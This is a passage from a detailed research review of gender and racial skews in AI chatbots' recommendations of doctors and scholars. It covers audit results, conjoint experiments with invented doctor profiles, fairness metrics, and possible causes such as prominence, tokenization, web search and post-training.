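| Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues | 43 | 6.7 million scholars in six disciplines | Score without a direction | Score without a direction |
| *Who Gets Recommended?* | 3 | 50 hand-picked scholars in each area | No significant difference | No significant difference |

### Race: opposite directions, different benchmarks

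All six models Barolo and colleagues tested named too few physicists with Asian names and too many with White names. Most of the models also slightly over-represented Latino and Black names. ChatGPT's list of oncologists, by contrast, had too many Asian doctors and too few White and Hispanic doctors.

These results don't necessarily conflict, because the physics benchmark was international, while every oncologist in Agrawal's study worked in the United States. Barolo and colleagues found that US-based scholars made up 30% of the benchmark but more than half of the recommendations in every task. Favoring US-based scholars could by itself lower the share of Asian names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of physicists in the United States and 50% of those elsewhere have Asian names. A benchmark that is 30% US-based would have 41% Asian names, but a list that is half US-based would have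 35%, even if the model ignored race.

The differences in *Who Gets Recommended?* were small but closer to Agrawal's. GPT-4o and GLM-4 named slightly fewer White scholars than the benchmark and slightly more Asian and Latino ones, especially GPT-4o, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The race labels were also unreliable. When the researchers reclassified the names with other software, one program reached a kappa of only 0.33 to 0.38 for race, although the gender labels matched perfectly after they excluded ambiguous names.

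This audit also used a different benchmark, a set of scholars chosen for their importance, while Barolo and colleagues compared their lists with everyone who had published in the society's journals.

### Gender: the shortest lists had the fewest women

Barolo and colleagues found that, on average, the models slightly over-represented both men and women. Both could be over-represented because the researchers put names that could belong to either gender in a third category, and the models listed too few people from it. Some of the missing names may be Asian, since many Asian names do not reveal gender when written in the Latin alphabet.

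When Barolo and colleagues asked for only the top five physicists, four of the six models named no women. This is weak evidence of a preference for men, because women are about 14% of authors in condensed matter, the largest subfield, and at that share a random list of five would have no women 47% of the time. Repeating the request for a month adds little evidence if a model keeps naming the same five people.

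The lists also partly followed the makeup of each subfield. Women are 32% of authors in physics education research, and four of the models named a higher proportion of women there than in condensed matter.

### Prominent people, again

Every model in Barolo and colleagues' audit favoured physicists with long careers, many publications and many citations. When asked for the top five or for senior scholars, the models named physicists who typically ranked above about 78% of the benchmark on these measures. Nobel laureates made up about half of Gemma's recommendations.

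Asking for younger people only partly offset the preference for established ones. Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues asked for either junior or senior professors and checked how long each person had been publishing. The people listed matched the requested career stage about 33 percentage points more often when the request was for senior professors. This was an average over six disciplines, so the preference is not limited to physics. A patient who asked for a recently qualified oncologist might have the same difficulty, though nobody seems to have tested this.

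### How list length affects a fairness score

The two newer audits in the series summarise how closely a list matches its benchmark with a parity score. Espín-Noboa and Méndez calculate it as follows:

parity = 1 − ½ × (sum of the gaps between each group's share of the list and its share of the benchmark, ignoring plus and minus signs)

The score measures how large a skew is, but not which group it favours. If women are 30% of a field, a list that is 20% women and one that is 40% women both score 0.9.

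It can also be misleading for short lists. In the same field, a list of one name scores 0.7 if the person is a man and 0.3 if the person is a woman. A model that always named a man would average 0.7, while one that chose people at random would average 0.58. Researchers can avoid this by combining the names from many lists before comparing them with the benchmark.

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues recognise that longer lists score higher partly for this mathematical reason. Asking for ten scholars instead of one raised the average parity score by about 0.20 for gender and 0.10 for ethnicity. It also made the lists less accurate. The share of real scholars who worked in the requested field fell by about 42 percentage points, and the share in the right country fell by about 22. If the same holds for lists of doctors, asking for ten oncologists, as Agrawal did, would produce more errors than asking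 for one.

### Location, model and web search

Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues also varied the user's stated location, placing a student or recruiter in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. Location accounted for 24% of the variation in the ethnic diversity of the names, and the choice of model for 2%. The choice of English, Spanish or German made almost no difference.

The studies of eye doctors and eyelid surgeons suggest that the choice of chatbot can matter much more than this. With the same prompt and 20 cities, the share of women among eye doctors ranged from 1.6% to 29.5% across chatbots. One reason for the contrast may be that five countries on four continents differ more from each other than American cities do, so location could affect the scholars' lists more. Neither result shows how much of the racial mix in a list of oncologists comes from the city and how much from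 the chatbot.

More accurate models were not reliably fairer. Across the 43 models, technical quality correlated only weakly with parity (0.29), and the correlation was not statistically significant. Larger models, commercial models and models that reason before answering generally made fewer factual errors, but their lists were not correspondingly closer to the benchmark. Newer chatbots may therefore name fewer nonexistent oncologists without naming a more representative group of real ones.

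Web search is the most relevant difference between these audits and what patients now use. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested it on two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now out of date. Search generally reduced the gender and ethnic diversity of the lists, and in lists of the top 100 physicists it also reduced parity with the benchmark. Lower diversity alone does not necessarily mean a worse match, because their diversity score is highest when every group has an equal share, which is far from the truth in physics.

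Search might affect lists of doctors differently from lists of physicists. A search for leading physicists is likely to find pages about prizes and famous discoveries, while a search for a local oncologist can find a hospital directory that lists every doctor on staff.

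## Does a doctor's name change the recommendation when all else is equal?

In what appears to be the only experiment on this question, models recommended doctors with female names, and with most minority names, slightly more often than equivalent doctors with male or White names. The differences were one to three percentage points, far smaller than the effects of patient ratings and fees. Tests of newer models on other kinds of decisions have mostly found smaller differences or none.

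Lists of real doctors can't settle the question, because doctors with different names also have different careers. Economists studying employers solved the same problem with the correspondence audit, which presents otherwise equivalent candidates under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, describe the best-known example, a 2004 study in which fictitious résumés with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. A conjoint experiment randomly varies every attribute, not just the name, so researchers can separate the effect of each one and compare, say, the effect of a female name with that of a better rating.

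### Five invented doctors at a time

Gillani and Baig's test with invented family doctors was a conjoint experiment. Each model saw the five doctors as short profiles, or cards, and had to give a reason for its choice in a sentence or two. Every card described a board-certified doctor within 20 minutes of the patient who was accepting new patients. A computer program set everything else at random:

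- the patient rating (3.9, 4.3 or 4.7 out of 5), the number of reviews (12, 85 or 400) and the age of the latest one
- the fee for a first visit ($90, $140 or $190)
- years in practice (8, 18 or 28)
- whether the doctor belonged to a university hospital system, offered video or phone visits, and responded to feedback
- the doctor's name, such as "Dr. Priya Sharma", which signalled one of two genders and one of five ethnic groups
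- the card's place in the list

Because the program set each feature independently, doctors with Hispanic names had the same ratings and fees, on average, as doctors with White names. Any consistent difference in how often the models chose each group must come from the names.

The researchers wrote prompts for three patients: one new in town, one with a chronic condition and one without insurance. They worded each patient's request in nine ways and made 112 sets of cards for each combination, or 3,024 in total. Seven models responded to every set, giving about 21,000 choices. The rest of the 40,068 responses came from repeating parts of the experiment under altered conditions, such as presenting the cards as web-search snippets, which barely changed the main results. Six were small models that anyone can download, with roughly three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside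 a model). The seventh was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, from 2024.

The quantity they estimated is the average marginal component effect. For a female name, it is:

effect = chance of being chosen with a female name − chance of being chosen with a male name

This is an average over all the combinations of ratings, fees and other features that the program could give the doctor and the four competitors. Gillani and Baig calculated it with a regression that adjusts for chance imbalances between the cards.

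### Ratings and fees mattered most

With five cards in each set, a doctor has a 20% chance of being chosen if the model picks at random. Raising the rating from 3.9 to 4.7 increased the chance of being chosen by 31.4 percentage points, and raising the fee from $90 to $190 reduced it by 20.0. Having 400 reviews instead of 12 increased it by 8.4. Belonging to a university hospital system made no significant difference in this experiment, although chatbots asked for real eye doctors named a disproportionate number of academics. Academics may appear in those lists because more has been written about them, rather than because of the affiliation itself.

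The effects of names were much smaller. They are easier to picture as the share of each ethnic group's cards that were chosen. The average across all cards must be 20%. If the five groups have equal numbers of cards, the share for White names is 20% minus the average of the five groups' effects, counting the effect for White names as zero. That average is about 1.5 points, so the share for White names is about 18.5%. Adding each other group's effect to 18.5% gives that group's share.

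| Name on the card | Effect in percentage points (95% margin) | Share of cards chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Male | Reference | 18.7% |
| Female | +2.5 (1.8 to 3.2) | 21.3% |
| White | Reference | 18.5% |
| Black | +1.3 (0.3 to 2.4) | 19.9% |
| Hispanic | +2.8 (1.7 to 3.9) | 21.4% |
| East Asian | +0.3 (−0.8 to 1.3), not significant | 18.8% |
| South Asian | +2.9 (1.7 to 4.0) | 21.4% |

The effects of gender and ethnicity are roughly additive. White men had the lowest share, about 17.7%, and Hispanic women had the highest, about 23.3%. A Hispanic woman was about a third more likely to be chosen than a White man with the same profile.

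Gillani and Baig also express the effects in dollars. A doctor lost 20 points when the fee rose by $100, or 0.2 points per dollar, so a female name was worth the same as a $12.50 discount. The doctor lost 14.5 points over the first $50 of the increase and only 5.6 over the second, so the same name was worth about $9 at the low end of the fee range and $23 at the high end. A female name was worth $31 when the patient was new in town, but only $2.40, which was not significant, when the patient was uninsured.

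Effects of this size would be very hard to notice in a list of real oncologists. If 36% of the available oncologists were women and a model favoured them as much as it did here, women would make up about 39% of its recommendations. Detecting that difference would take about 2,000 independent names.

These name effects also could not explain why ChatGPT's list in Agrawal's study had almost double the expected share of Asian oncologists. If a quarter of oncologists were Asian and all of them had the full South Asian advantage over everyone else, their share of recommendations would rise only from 25% to about 28%.

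### The reasons models gave

Gillani and Baig searched about 21,000 of the models' stated reasons for mentions of each attribute. Depending on the model, 57–91% of the reasons mentioned the rating and 42–56% mentioned the price. No more than 0.03% mentioned gender, and the same was true of ethnicity.

About half the cards had female names, but women received about 53% of the recommendations, so gender must have changed at least 3% of the choices, or more than 600. At most about six of the one-sentence reasons mentioned it. A reason that short will naturally leave out small influences, but that can't fully explain a gap this large.

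Longer explanations don't reliably reveal bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that reasoned in writing before deciding which job applicants to interview. It counted a preference as hidden if it affected decisions but the models cited it in no more than 30% of the decisions that changed. It found hidden preferences of about three to five points for women and for applicants with Black-sounding names. In other cases the models cited gender or race more often than that, so written reasoning sometimes reveals the preference. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that bias in the reasoning was only moderately correlated with bias in the answers (below 0.6 in most cases).

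A patient who asks a chatbot why it recommended a particular doctor is therefore unlikely to learn whether the name played a part.

### How far the result can be trusted

The most serious weakness is that models preferred some names to others of the same gender and ethnicity, perhaps because they were more familiar. Each combination of gender and ethnicity had only four first names and four surnames. If a model responds to the group that a name signals, it shouldn't matter which of the group's names a card carries. Gillani and Baig planned a test of this in advance, and the experiment failed it (p < 0.001).

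The published test statistics give a rough idea of how much this matters. If names made no difference, each statistic would be about 1 per comparison. For names within the same group it was 370 over 30 comparisons, or about 12 each. For the ethnic groups it was 45 over four comparisons, or about 11 each. The ethnic groups therefore differed no more than one would expect from a few randomly chosen names per group if ethnicity had no effect. The gender result is stronger, at 50 for one comparison, but it is only borderline by the same reasoning. This calculation is approximate because the statistics may come from different kinds of model, but the margins in the table above are almost certainly too narrow.

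A model's scores can vary erratically between individual names. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) had a DeepSeek model score the same orthopaedic surgeon's résumé under different Indian names. The model gave "Rahul Damor" 30 out of 100 and "Rahul Tiwari" 70, but gave both 72 on a stronger version of the résumé. The study found no significant difference between the two groups of surnames to which these names belong. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), which tested patients' names instead of doctors', recommends using several names per group because results can vary by individual name. It also recommends measuring how often a model changes its answer when the prompt stays the same. In the doctor experiment, the models repeated their most common choice between 73% and 99% of the time.

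Another limitation is that the doctors were all in family medicine. An oncology patient might give more weight to experience or a hospital affiliation, so the name might matter less.

The panel also included no reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The researchers tried one, a small DeepSeek model, but excluded it because it reached its output limit before giving an answer.

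Gillani and Baig piloted four larger Claude models on the first 50 sets of cards. All four chose women more often than men (22–24% of cards versus 16–19%), which fits the main result. The pattern for ethnicity was different. The models chose 31–36% of the cards with East Asian names, 12–19% of those with White names and 9–13% of those with Black names.

This pattern is weak evidence. Fifty sets contain about 50 cards per ethnic group, so East Asian names were chosen around 16 times when 10 would be expected. All four models were given the same cards, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If East Asian names happened to fall on cards with high ratings and low fees, every model would have favoured them.

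### Choosing doctors for specialist training

An experiment on models that are now out of date suggests that the effect of a name depends on the specialty. In *Evaluation of Bias Towards Medical Professionals in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 Haiku and Mistral Large to rank fictitious applicants for residency, the specialist training that follows medical school. The models ranked five résumés at a time. The researchers made the résumés from five templates, changing the applicant's stated race and gender in some tests and only the name in others.

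Chen and colleagues found that women and minority applicants made up a larger share of the models' choices than of the medical workforce. The fair comparison is with the applicant pool, because the study's design made this result almost inevitable. Half of the applicants were women, and each of four racial groups made up a quarter. A model that picked at random would have chosen women for about half of the orthopaedics places, in a field where 5.9% of doctors are women.

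The table shows how often the models ranked a woman first when only names signalled race and gender. The percentages come from adding up the published figures for each racial group.

| Residency | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Haiku | Mistral Large | Women among applicants | Women in the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetrics and gynecology | 61% | 77% | 63% | 50% | 61% |
| Family medicine | 59% | 61% | 55% | 50% | 42% |
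| Internal medicine | 57% | 54% | 53% | 50% | 39% |
| General surgery | 54% | 43% | 49% | 50% | 23% |
| Orthopaedics | 52% | 47% | 48% | 50% | 6% |

Each percentage seems to be based on 200 sets of applicants, which the model ranked five times each. Ranking the same set again adds little information, so the margin of error is probably about seven points either way. Chance could therefore explain most of the figures for internal medicine, surgery and orthopaedics, but not the preference for women in obstetrics and gynecology.

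The doctor experiment used family medicine, one of the specialties in which these models leaned towards women. The same models might favour women among gynecologic oncologists but not among surgical oncologists, and a single figure for "oncologists" would not show that difference.

When only surnames signalled race, GPT-4 ranked an Asian applicant first for internal medicine 24% of the time, against an expected 25%. Claude 3 Haiku did so 34% of the time and Mistral Large 32%. GPT-4 also powered the ChatGPT version that produced the surplus of Asian oncologists in Agrawal's study, so that surplus probably did not come from a preference for Asian surnames, though OpenAI may have changed the model between the two studies.

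Roy and colleagues tested four newer models on 14 jobs, again including orthopaedic surgeon. When asked to invent names for orthopaedic surgeons, the models produced female names less than 0.3% of the time. But when they scored identical résumés with names common among US ethnic groups, three of the four showed no significant differences by gender or ethnicity. The exception was Nvidia's Nemotron, whose median score for the same orthopaedic résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. As in Agrawal's study, a strong stereotype about who does a job did not predict whom the models would choose.

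### Thirty-six comparisons, no clear difference

The main evidence against a general effect of names is Vohra and Ravikiran's *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026). They gave five 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, job applications, loan applications, and descriptions of emergency patients. Each area had 12 profiles, and each profile appeared under 40 names. The models rated profiles from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions about them, and ranked them four at a time with ties allowed.

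The 36 tests compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White ones, and female names with male ones, across three areas and three question formats. No difference remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. In hiring, Black applicants were 0.2 percentage points less likely than White applicants to get a yes, with a margin of error from 0.5 points less likely to 0.2 points more likely.

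This result is closer to the doctor experiment's than it first appears. The models rated Black job applicants 0.047 points higher than White ones on the five-point scale, with a margin from 0.002 to 0.092. The gap for loans was almost the same. Neither gap was statistically significant after the correction, but both are similar in direction and size to the doctor experiment's effect for Black names. The hiring gap is 0.04 standard deviations (a common unit for comparing different scales), and the doctor experiment's effect is about 0.03.

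The rankings, which most resemble choosing one doctor from several, were the least sensitive test. The 2.5-point effect of a female name in the doctor experiment is about 0.06 standard deviations, but the main ranking tests could reliably detect only effects of 0.12 or more. Vohra and Ravikiran later added enough hiring rankings to detect a Black–White difference of 0.07 and found none. So names probably don't have a large effect on these models' rankings, but they could have one as small as in the doctor experiment.

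### Why the answers differ

A small preference shows more easily in some question formats than in others. Suppose a model judges two doctors equally good but slightly favors one name. If it must choose one doctor, that preference can decide every choice between them. If it rates each doctor from 1 to 5, both may get a 4, and if it judges whether each is acceptable, both get a yes. The doctor experiment required a choice, so it could detect preferences that the other formats would miss.

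Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from résumés for 14 jobs. Nemotron's scores out of 100 fell for all 14 jobs, but its yes-or-no decisions about whom to shortlist changed for only two. A test that uses only yes-or-no questions can therefore easily fail to detect the effect of a name.

The format of the question may even reverse a model's preference. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge requests for financial help. The models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but ranked some minority groups lower when they compared requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find the same reversal when they tested for it in hiring, lending and triage. They suggest that part of the reversal may come from requiring a ranking without ties, since the models in their own study could declare ties.

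The result also depends on the exact question. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* reports that nearly all of the 22 models tested across 70 professions favored women. But in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), a model that was more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé also recommended paying her less.

Models may also behave differently if a comparison looks like a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one profile that differed only in the applicants' names, the models tied them every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. That share fell to 2% when the profiles also differed in quality. But the models also tied profiles that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the test-like format masked a racial preference.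 The cards in the doctor experiment differed in many ways, so they probably looked like an ordinary comparison.

A candidate's position can matter as much as their name. In the doctor experiment, the first three places did about equally well, while doctors listed fourth did 3.3 points worse and those listed fifth did 6.2 points worse. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the first candidate had an advantage about twice as large as their largest demographic difference, though the two estimates were too imprecise to be confident which was larger. In Roy and colleagues' study, the models instead favoured the last résumé, and two models chose the stronger of two résumés less than half the time when it came first.

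A doctor's position in the list can't explain the average effect of a name if researchers shuffle the order, as Gillani and Baig did, but it can create a false effect if they don't. Position could also disadvantage real doctors. For example, if a hospital gives a chatbot its directory in alphabetical order, Dr. Zhang will always be near the bottom.

Results can also mislead if one group's names happen to be assigned to weaker profiles. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, rewording the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. They then found that their schedule had given Black names weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01 points.

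The choice of models probably explains some of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues tested 14 models on about 24,000 pairs of job applicants who were identical except that one had a Black name and the other a White name, and ran a similar test for gender.

| Model | Released | Racial gap in callbacks | Gender gap in callbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | May 2023 | 2.1 points for White names | 1.9 points for men |
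| GPT-4o mini | July 2024 | 0.6 points for Black names | 1.9 points for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | 3.0 points for Black names | 0.8 points for women |
| GPT-5.4 mini | March 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |

GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B were in the doctor experiment, so the direction of its results is not specific to doctors. Changes in how companies train their models may explain the shift since 2023. But some newer models are not neutral. GLM-5.1, from April 2026, favoured Black names by 1.6 points, and Qwen3.5, one of the five models that Vohra and Ravikiran used, favoured them by 1.0.

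Reasoning may also reduce the effect. In a small, exploratory test, Vohra and Ravikiran let two of their models reason before rating job applicants, and the advantage for Black names fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

Finally, simple profiles may understate the effect. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with hiring prompts that produced little bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps of up to 12 points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The models also reacted to signs of race other than names, such as membership of a historically Black college's alumni group. Real doctors' profiles often say where they trained, and patients often ask for "the top" oncologists, but nobody seems to have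 tested whether either affects a chatbot's recommendations in the same way.

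## What produces the skew?

A model's preference for certain names is one possible cause of the skew. Other causes act earlier, by affecting which doctors the model can recall from its training or find in a search. Nobody seems to have tested these earlier causes on lists of oncologists. The evidence comes from studies of physicists, estate agents, social media posts and invented patients, so it helps to check whether each cause predicts the pattern in Agrawal's study. In that study, ChatGPT overrepresented Asian oncologists, underrepresented White and Hispanic ones, and named women in about the same proportion as in the profession. It named no Black oncologists, but that could easily be chance.

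### Doctors whom people write about often

A model that answers from memory can name only people who appear prominently enough in its training data. Espín-Noboa and Méndez describe a test in which GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 were more likely to recognise scientists with more citations, although an older test of GPT-3.5 found no consistent pattern. Models show a similar preference when choosing papers. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) cites research in which models writing reference lists favoured much-cited papers even more than human authors do, and another study in which models reviewing papers gave prestige more weight than merit. Chatbots' preference for academic eye doctors could have the same origin.

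Espín-Noboa and Méndez also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. At higher temperatures, the models named different physicists from one answer to the next, but the mix of genders and ethnic groups hardly changed. Asking a chatbot again may therefore produce new names but a similar mix, because the model draws on the same pool of people it learned about in training.

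Prominence probably works against women and Black oncologists. Healio's 2021 report described both groups as poorly represented in the leadership of academic oncology. The effect of prominence on Asian oncologists is less clear. The models that Barolo and colleagues tested favoured highly cited physicists and named too few Asian scholars and too many White ones, the reverse of the pattern in ChatGPT's list. Prominence could still explain why ChatGPT named too many Asian oncologists if they are especially common at the large research hospitals that people write about most, but none of these studies measured that.

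Appearing on a magazine's "top doctor" list is a more specific kind of prominence. A page titled "Top oncologists in Houston" almost repeats Agrawal's prompt, so a model trained on such pages could reproduce their names, along with any skew in how the publishers chose them. To test this, researchers would need to compare the chatbot's names with the published lists, and the race and gender of the listed doctors with those of the workforce. Agrawal compared ChatGPT's names only with the workforce, so the study can't show whether ChatGPT introduced the skew or copied it.

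### Names that may be easier to recall

A model may name some doctors more easily than others who are equally prominent. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens. A common name is often a single token, while a rarer one takes several, so a model might handle "Emily" as one token and "Emilee" as two. In *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) looked up almost half a million first names from Florida voter records in the vocabularies of 12 models. Only 4,052 were single tokens in all 12.

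Whether a name gets its own token depends partly on the race and gender associated with it. Among 7,469 fairly common names, about 47% of names typical of White people were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 46% of Asian names and 18% of Black names. The figure was 50% for men's names and 26% for women's names. Some of these differences arise because common and short names are more likely to be single tokens. After adjusting for frequency and length, Nayeem and Rafiei found that, relative to White names, the odds of being a single token were 1.55 times as high for Asian names, 0.47 times as high for Hispanic names, and 0.42 times as high for Black names.

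If single-token names are easier to recall, lists from memory should contain too many Asian doctors, too few Hispanic doctors, and too few women. ChatGPT's lists matched the first two predictions but not the third. The effect on real doctors is probably smaller than these odds suggest, because many Asian American doctors have the same first names as White ones.

Nayeem and Rafiei compared pairs of similar names, one a single token and the other split into two or three. In settings such as hiring and lending, the models' internal assessments of the two people differed, and altering those internal signals shifted the models' later choices. The study did not test recall, and Nayeem and Rafiei don't treat the number of tokens as the proven cause, since some names may have appeared more often in training.

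Shared names could also make some people seem more prominent than they are. When Sánchez-Guzmán and colleagues set the user's location to Japan, models recommended more prominent scholars than for any other country. The paper suggests that publication databases may confuse people whose names look identical in the Latin alphabet, which would merge several careers into one. Something similar could happen with doctors: if five oncologists are called David Kim, every article about one of them makes a model more likely to generate the name "Dr. David Kim".

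An invented name is also more likely to pass a researcher's check if it is common. If a chatbot invents an oncologist called Patel or Kim in a large city, a real one may well exist, while an invented doctor with a rare surname will almost always fail the check. Agrawal counted only names that matched a real oncologist in the right city. Because a few surnames are very common among Asian Americans, this check could have left too many Asian doctors in the final count, even if ChatGPT's original answers did not overrepresent them. Nobody has measured how often these accidental matches happen.

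### Pages that a search finds

When a chatbot searches the web, the names it recommends depend less on its memory and more on the pages it retrieves. The best evidence about those pages comes from Żatuchin's 2,400 requests for estate agents, car salespeople and insurance brokers in July 2026. Żatuchin's company has a commercial interest in the subject, but the paper reports several results that don't help its sales, including one that contradicts its earlier claim about employers' websites.

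The models named an individual in 25.8% of answers. This figure is a minimum because the detection software missed many names. The rate ranged from 9.3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 38.0% for Grok 4.5. It was much lower for insurance brokers (9.1%) than for estate agents (35.4%).

Answers that named somebody did not cite more sources, but they cited different ones:

| Type of page | Share of citations when the answer named a person | Share when it did not |
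|---|---|---|
| The person's own website | 3.5% | 0.9% |
| Portals for the trade, such as property sites | 11.0% | 6.8% |
| Companies' websites | 44.1% | 45.5% |

The differences for personal websites and portals were statistically significant, but the difference for companies' websites was not. These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. A portal that lists agents may lead the model to name one, or the model may select an agent first and then search for that agent's website.

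For doctors, a rating or booking site would correspond to a portal, and a hospital would correspond to a company. If the pattern carried over, an oncologist with a personal website and a full profile on a rating site would be more likely to appear than a colleague known only from a hospital's staff page. The effect on any racial group would depend on who has such pages, and Żatuchin reports no demographic result.

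Żatuchin cites a study of online freelance marketplaces that found a gender gap of about 10% in the number of reviews workers received. If women doctors had 10% fewer reviews, and a chatbot named doctors in proportion to their reviews, women's share of a list would fall from 32% to about 30%.

Search can also bring in people from the wrong place. Of the 2,400 answers, 7.6% cited a local business in an American city with the same name as the European city in the request, such as a car dealer in Warsaw, Indiana. A patient in Birmingham, Alabama, could similarly get names from Birmingham, England, where the mix of doctors is different.

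### Content that differs between groups

A model can favour a group without knowing anyone's race or gender if it prefers a kind of writing that the group produces more often. *LLM Recommenders Produce Demographic Inequality Through Content Preferences* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 10,000 posts from Twitter/X by 1,000 people who had reported their race, gender, age and other characteristics in a survey. Three models repeatedly chose 10 posts to recommend from sets of 100.

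At first the models received only the text of the posts. They strongly preferred longer, more negative posts about news and social issues. Such posts made up 49% of those by people aged 65 and over, but 15% of those by people aged 18 to 24, so the preference favoured older authors. The share of posts by people aged 65 and over was 3.5 percentage points higher among the posts the models recommended than among those they passed over.

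The racial differences ran in the same direction as those in ChatGPT's list of oncologists. All three models recommended too few posts by Black authors, by 1.6 to 2.7 percentage points, and too many by Asian authors. After Pagan and colleagues adjusted for topic, length, tone and similar features, the shortfall for Black authors remained significant for only one model, but the surplus for Asian authors barely changed, so those features don't explain it. Some other feature of the writing might, or the estimate might be wrong. The researchers warn that results for the smallest racial groups are uncertain.

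Results for gender were less consistent. Two models favoured men's posts and the third slightly favoured women's. When the instructions specified controversial posts, men's share rose by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

Pagan and colleagues then gave the models more information. Showing likes and follower counts generally widened the differences between groups, but adding each author's race, gender and other characteristics changed little. The second result fits the small effects of names in Gillani and Baig's experiment with invented doctors, and it suggests that hiding doctors' names would not make a list neutral.

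With doctors, the content would be biographies, staff pages and reviews. If a model recommended doctors more often when their profiles mentioned clinical trials, it would favour whichever group's profiles mention them more. But hospital biographies follow a much stricter formula than social media posts, so content may differ less between groups of doctors.

### Stereotypes in pictures, stories and invented patients

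Models also learn associations between jobs and groups, as Agrawal's job-role test showed. If those associations determined which real doctors a chatbot named, those doctors should resemble the fictional doctors that models produce.

*Generative AI in Medicine* used OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 to produce 100 pictures for each specialty. The radiation oncologists in these pictures don't resemble real ones, as the table shows.

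| Group | Real radiation oncologists | Generated pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 23.4% | 14% |
| Black | 3.3% | 5% |
| White | 60.5% | 74% |
| Other or unknown | 12.8% | 7% |

As in internal medicine, the pictures had too few Asian doctors and too many White ones, the reverse of ChatGPT's list. The gap remains if people of unknown race are left out, with Asian doctors making up about 27% of the real group and 15% of the pictures. The researchers ran no statistical tests on race because they found it too hard to judge from the pictures.

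The direction of the skew also changes with the specialty. In orthopaedics, 17.9% of the generated doctors were Asian, compared with 6.6% of real ones. DALL-E 2 is an old image generator, and a newer one could produce a different mix.

Models can exaggerate a real difference when they write stories. In the 2024 Flinders University study, 98% of the nurses in generated stories were women, while the share in the United States is close to nine in ten. That gap of about ten percentage points means the stories contained only about a fifth as many male nurses as they would have if they had matched the US workforce.

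*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar exaggeration with patients. The team had two reasoning models write 36,000 descriptions of American patients with 18 medical conditions, and compared each group's share with published figures for real patients. Bradley Menz, the first author of the story study, was also on this team. The table gives the median gap across the conditions, in percentage points.

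| Group | o3-mini (OpenAI) | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 | +31 |
| Asian | −4.6 | −4.4 |
| Hispanic | −14 | −8.8 |
| White | −8.2 | −21 |

The models heavily over-represented Black patients, more so than GPT-4 did in an earlier study, where the median gap was 15 points. They also exaggerated whichever gender was more common among real patients. In a small sample of DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, Docking and colleagues found that the model chose a patient's race on the basis that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using actual figures. If a model describes the most typical patient every time, a group with a slightly higher risk can make up most of the descriptions.

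The same habit would produce a list of oncologists who were mostly White men, the most typical members of the profession. ChatGPT's list was not mostly White men, so stereotypes of the profession probably had little influence on it. The only learned association that fits the list is the link between Asian people and oncologists in Agrawal's job-role test.

### Training that overcorrects

After a model learns to predict text, its developer trains it further to answer questions helpfully and avoid harmful responses. This stage, called post-training, often includes efforts to reduce bias. Gillani and Baig suggest that these efforts may have overcorrected, which would explain why the models in their experiment slightly favoured women and most minority groups. *The Unique Taste of LLMs for Papers* (2024) makes a similar suggestion about academic authors. In that study, the GPT-4 version of ChatGPT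 recommended slightly more Asian and Latino authors and slightly fewer White ones than were in the real mix, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Neither study tested whether post-training produces the skew. The best support comes from Gao and colleagues' hiring experiment, in which a 2023 OpenAI model favoured White names and men, while its 2024 successor favoured Black names and women. But developers also change the training data and model size between releases, so post-training is only one possible reason for the shift.

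Researchers could directly test whether post-training causes the preference for minority names, because developers have released some models both before and after post-training. These include Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, two of the models that Gillani and Baig used. Researchers could give both versions of a model the same invented doctors. If the preference appeared only in the later version, post-training would be the likely cause. The earlier version does not reliably follow instructions, so researchers would have to phrase the task as a text to complete.

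### Comparing the predictions

The table compares the direction of each proposed cause with ChatGPT's list. Web search is missing because its effect on each group is unknown.

| | Women | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prominence | Too few | Too few | Unknown | Too few (physics) | Too many (physics) |
| Single-token names | Too few | Too few | Too few | Too many | Too many |
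| Preferences for content (posts) | Varies by model | Too few | Unknown | Too many | Unknown |
| Stereotypes (pictures of internal medicine doctors) | Too few | Slightly too many | Unknown | Too few | Too many |
| Overcorrection in post-training | Too many | Too many | Too many | Too many | Too few |
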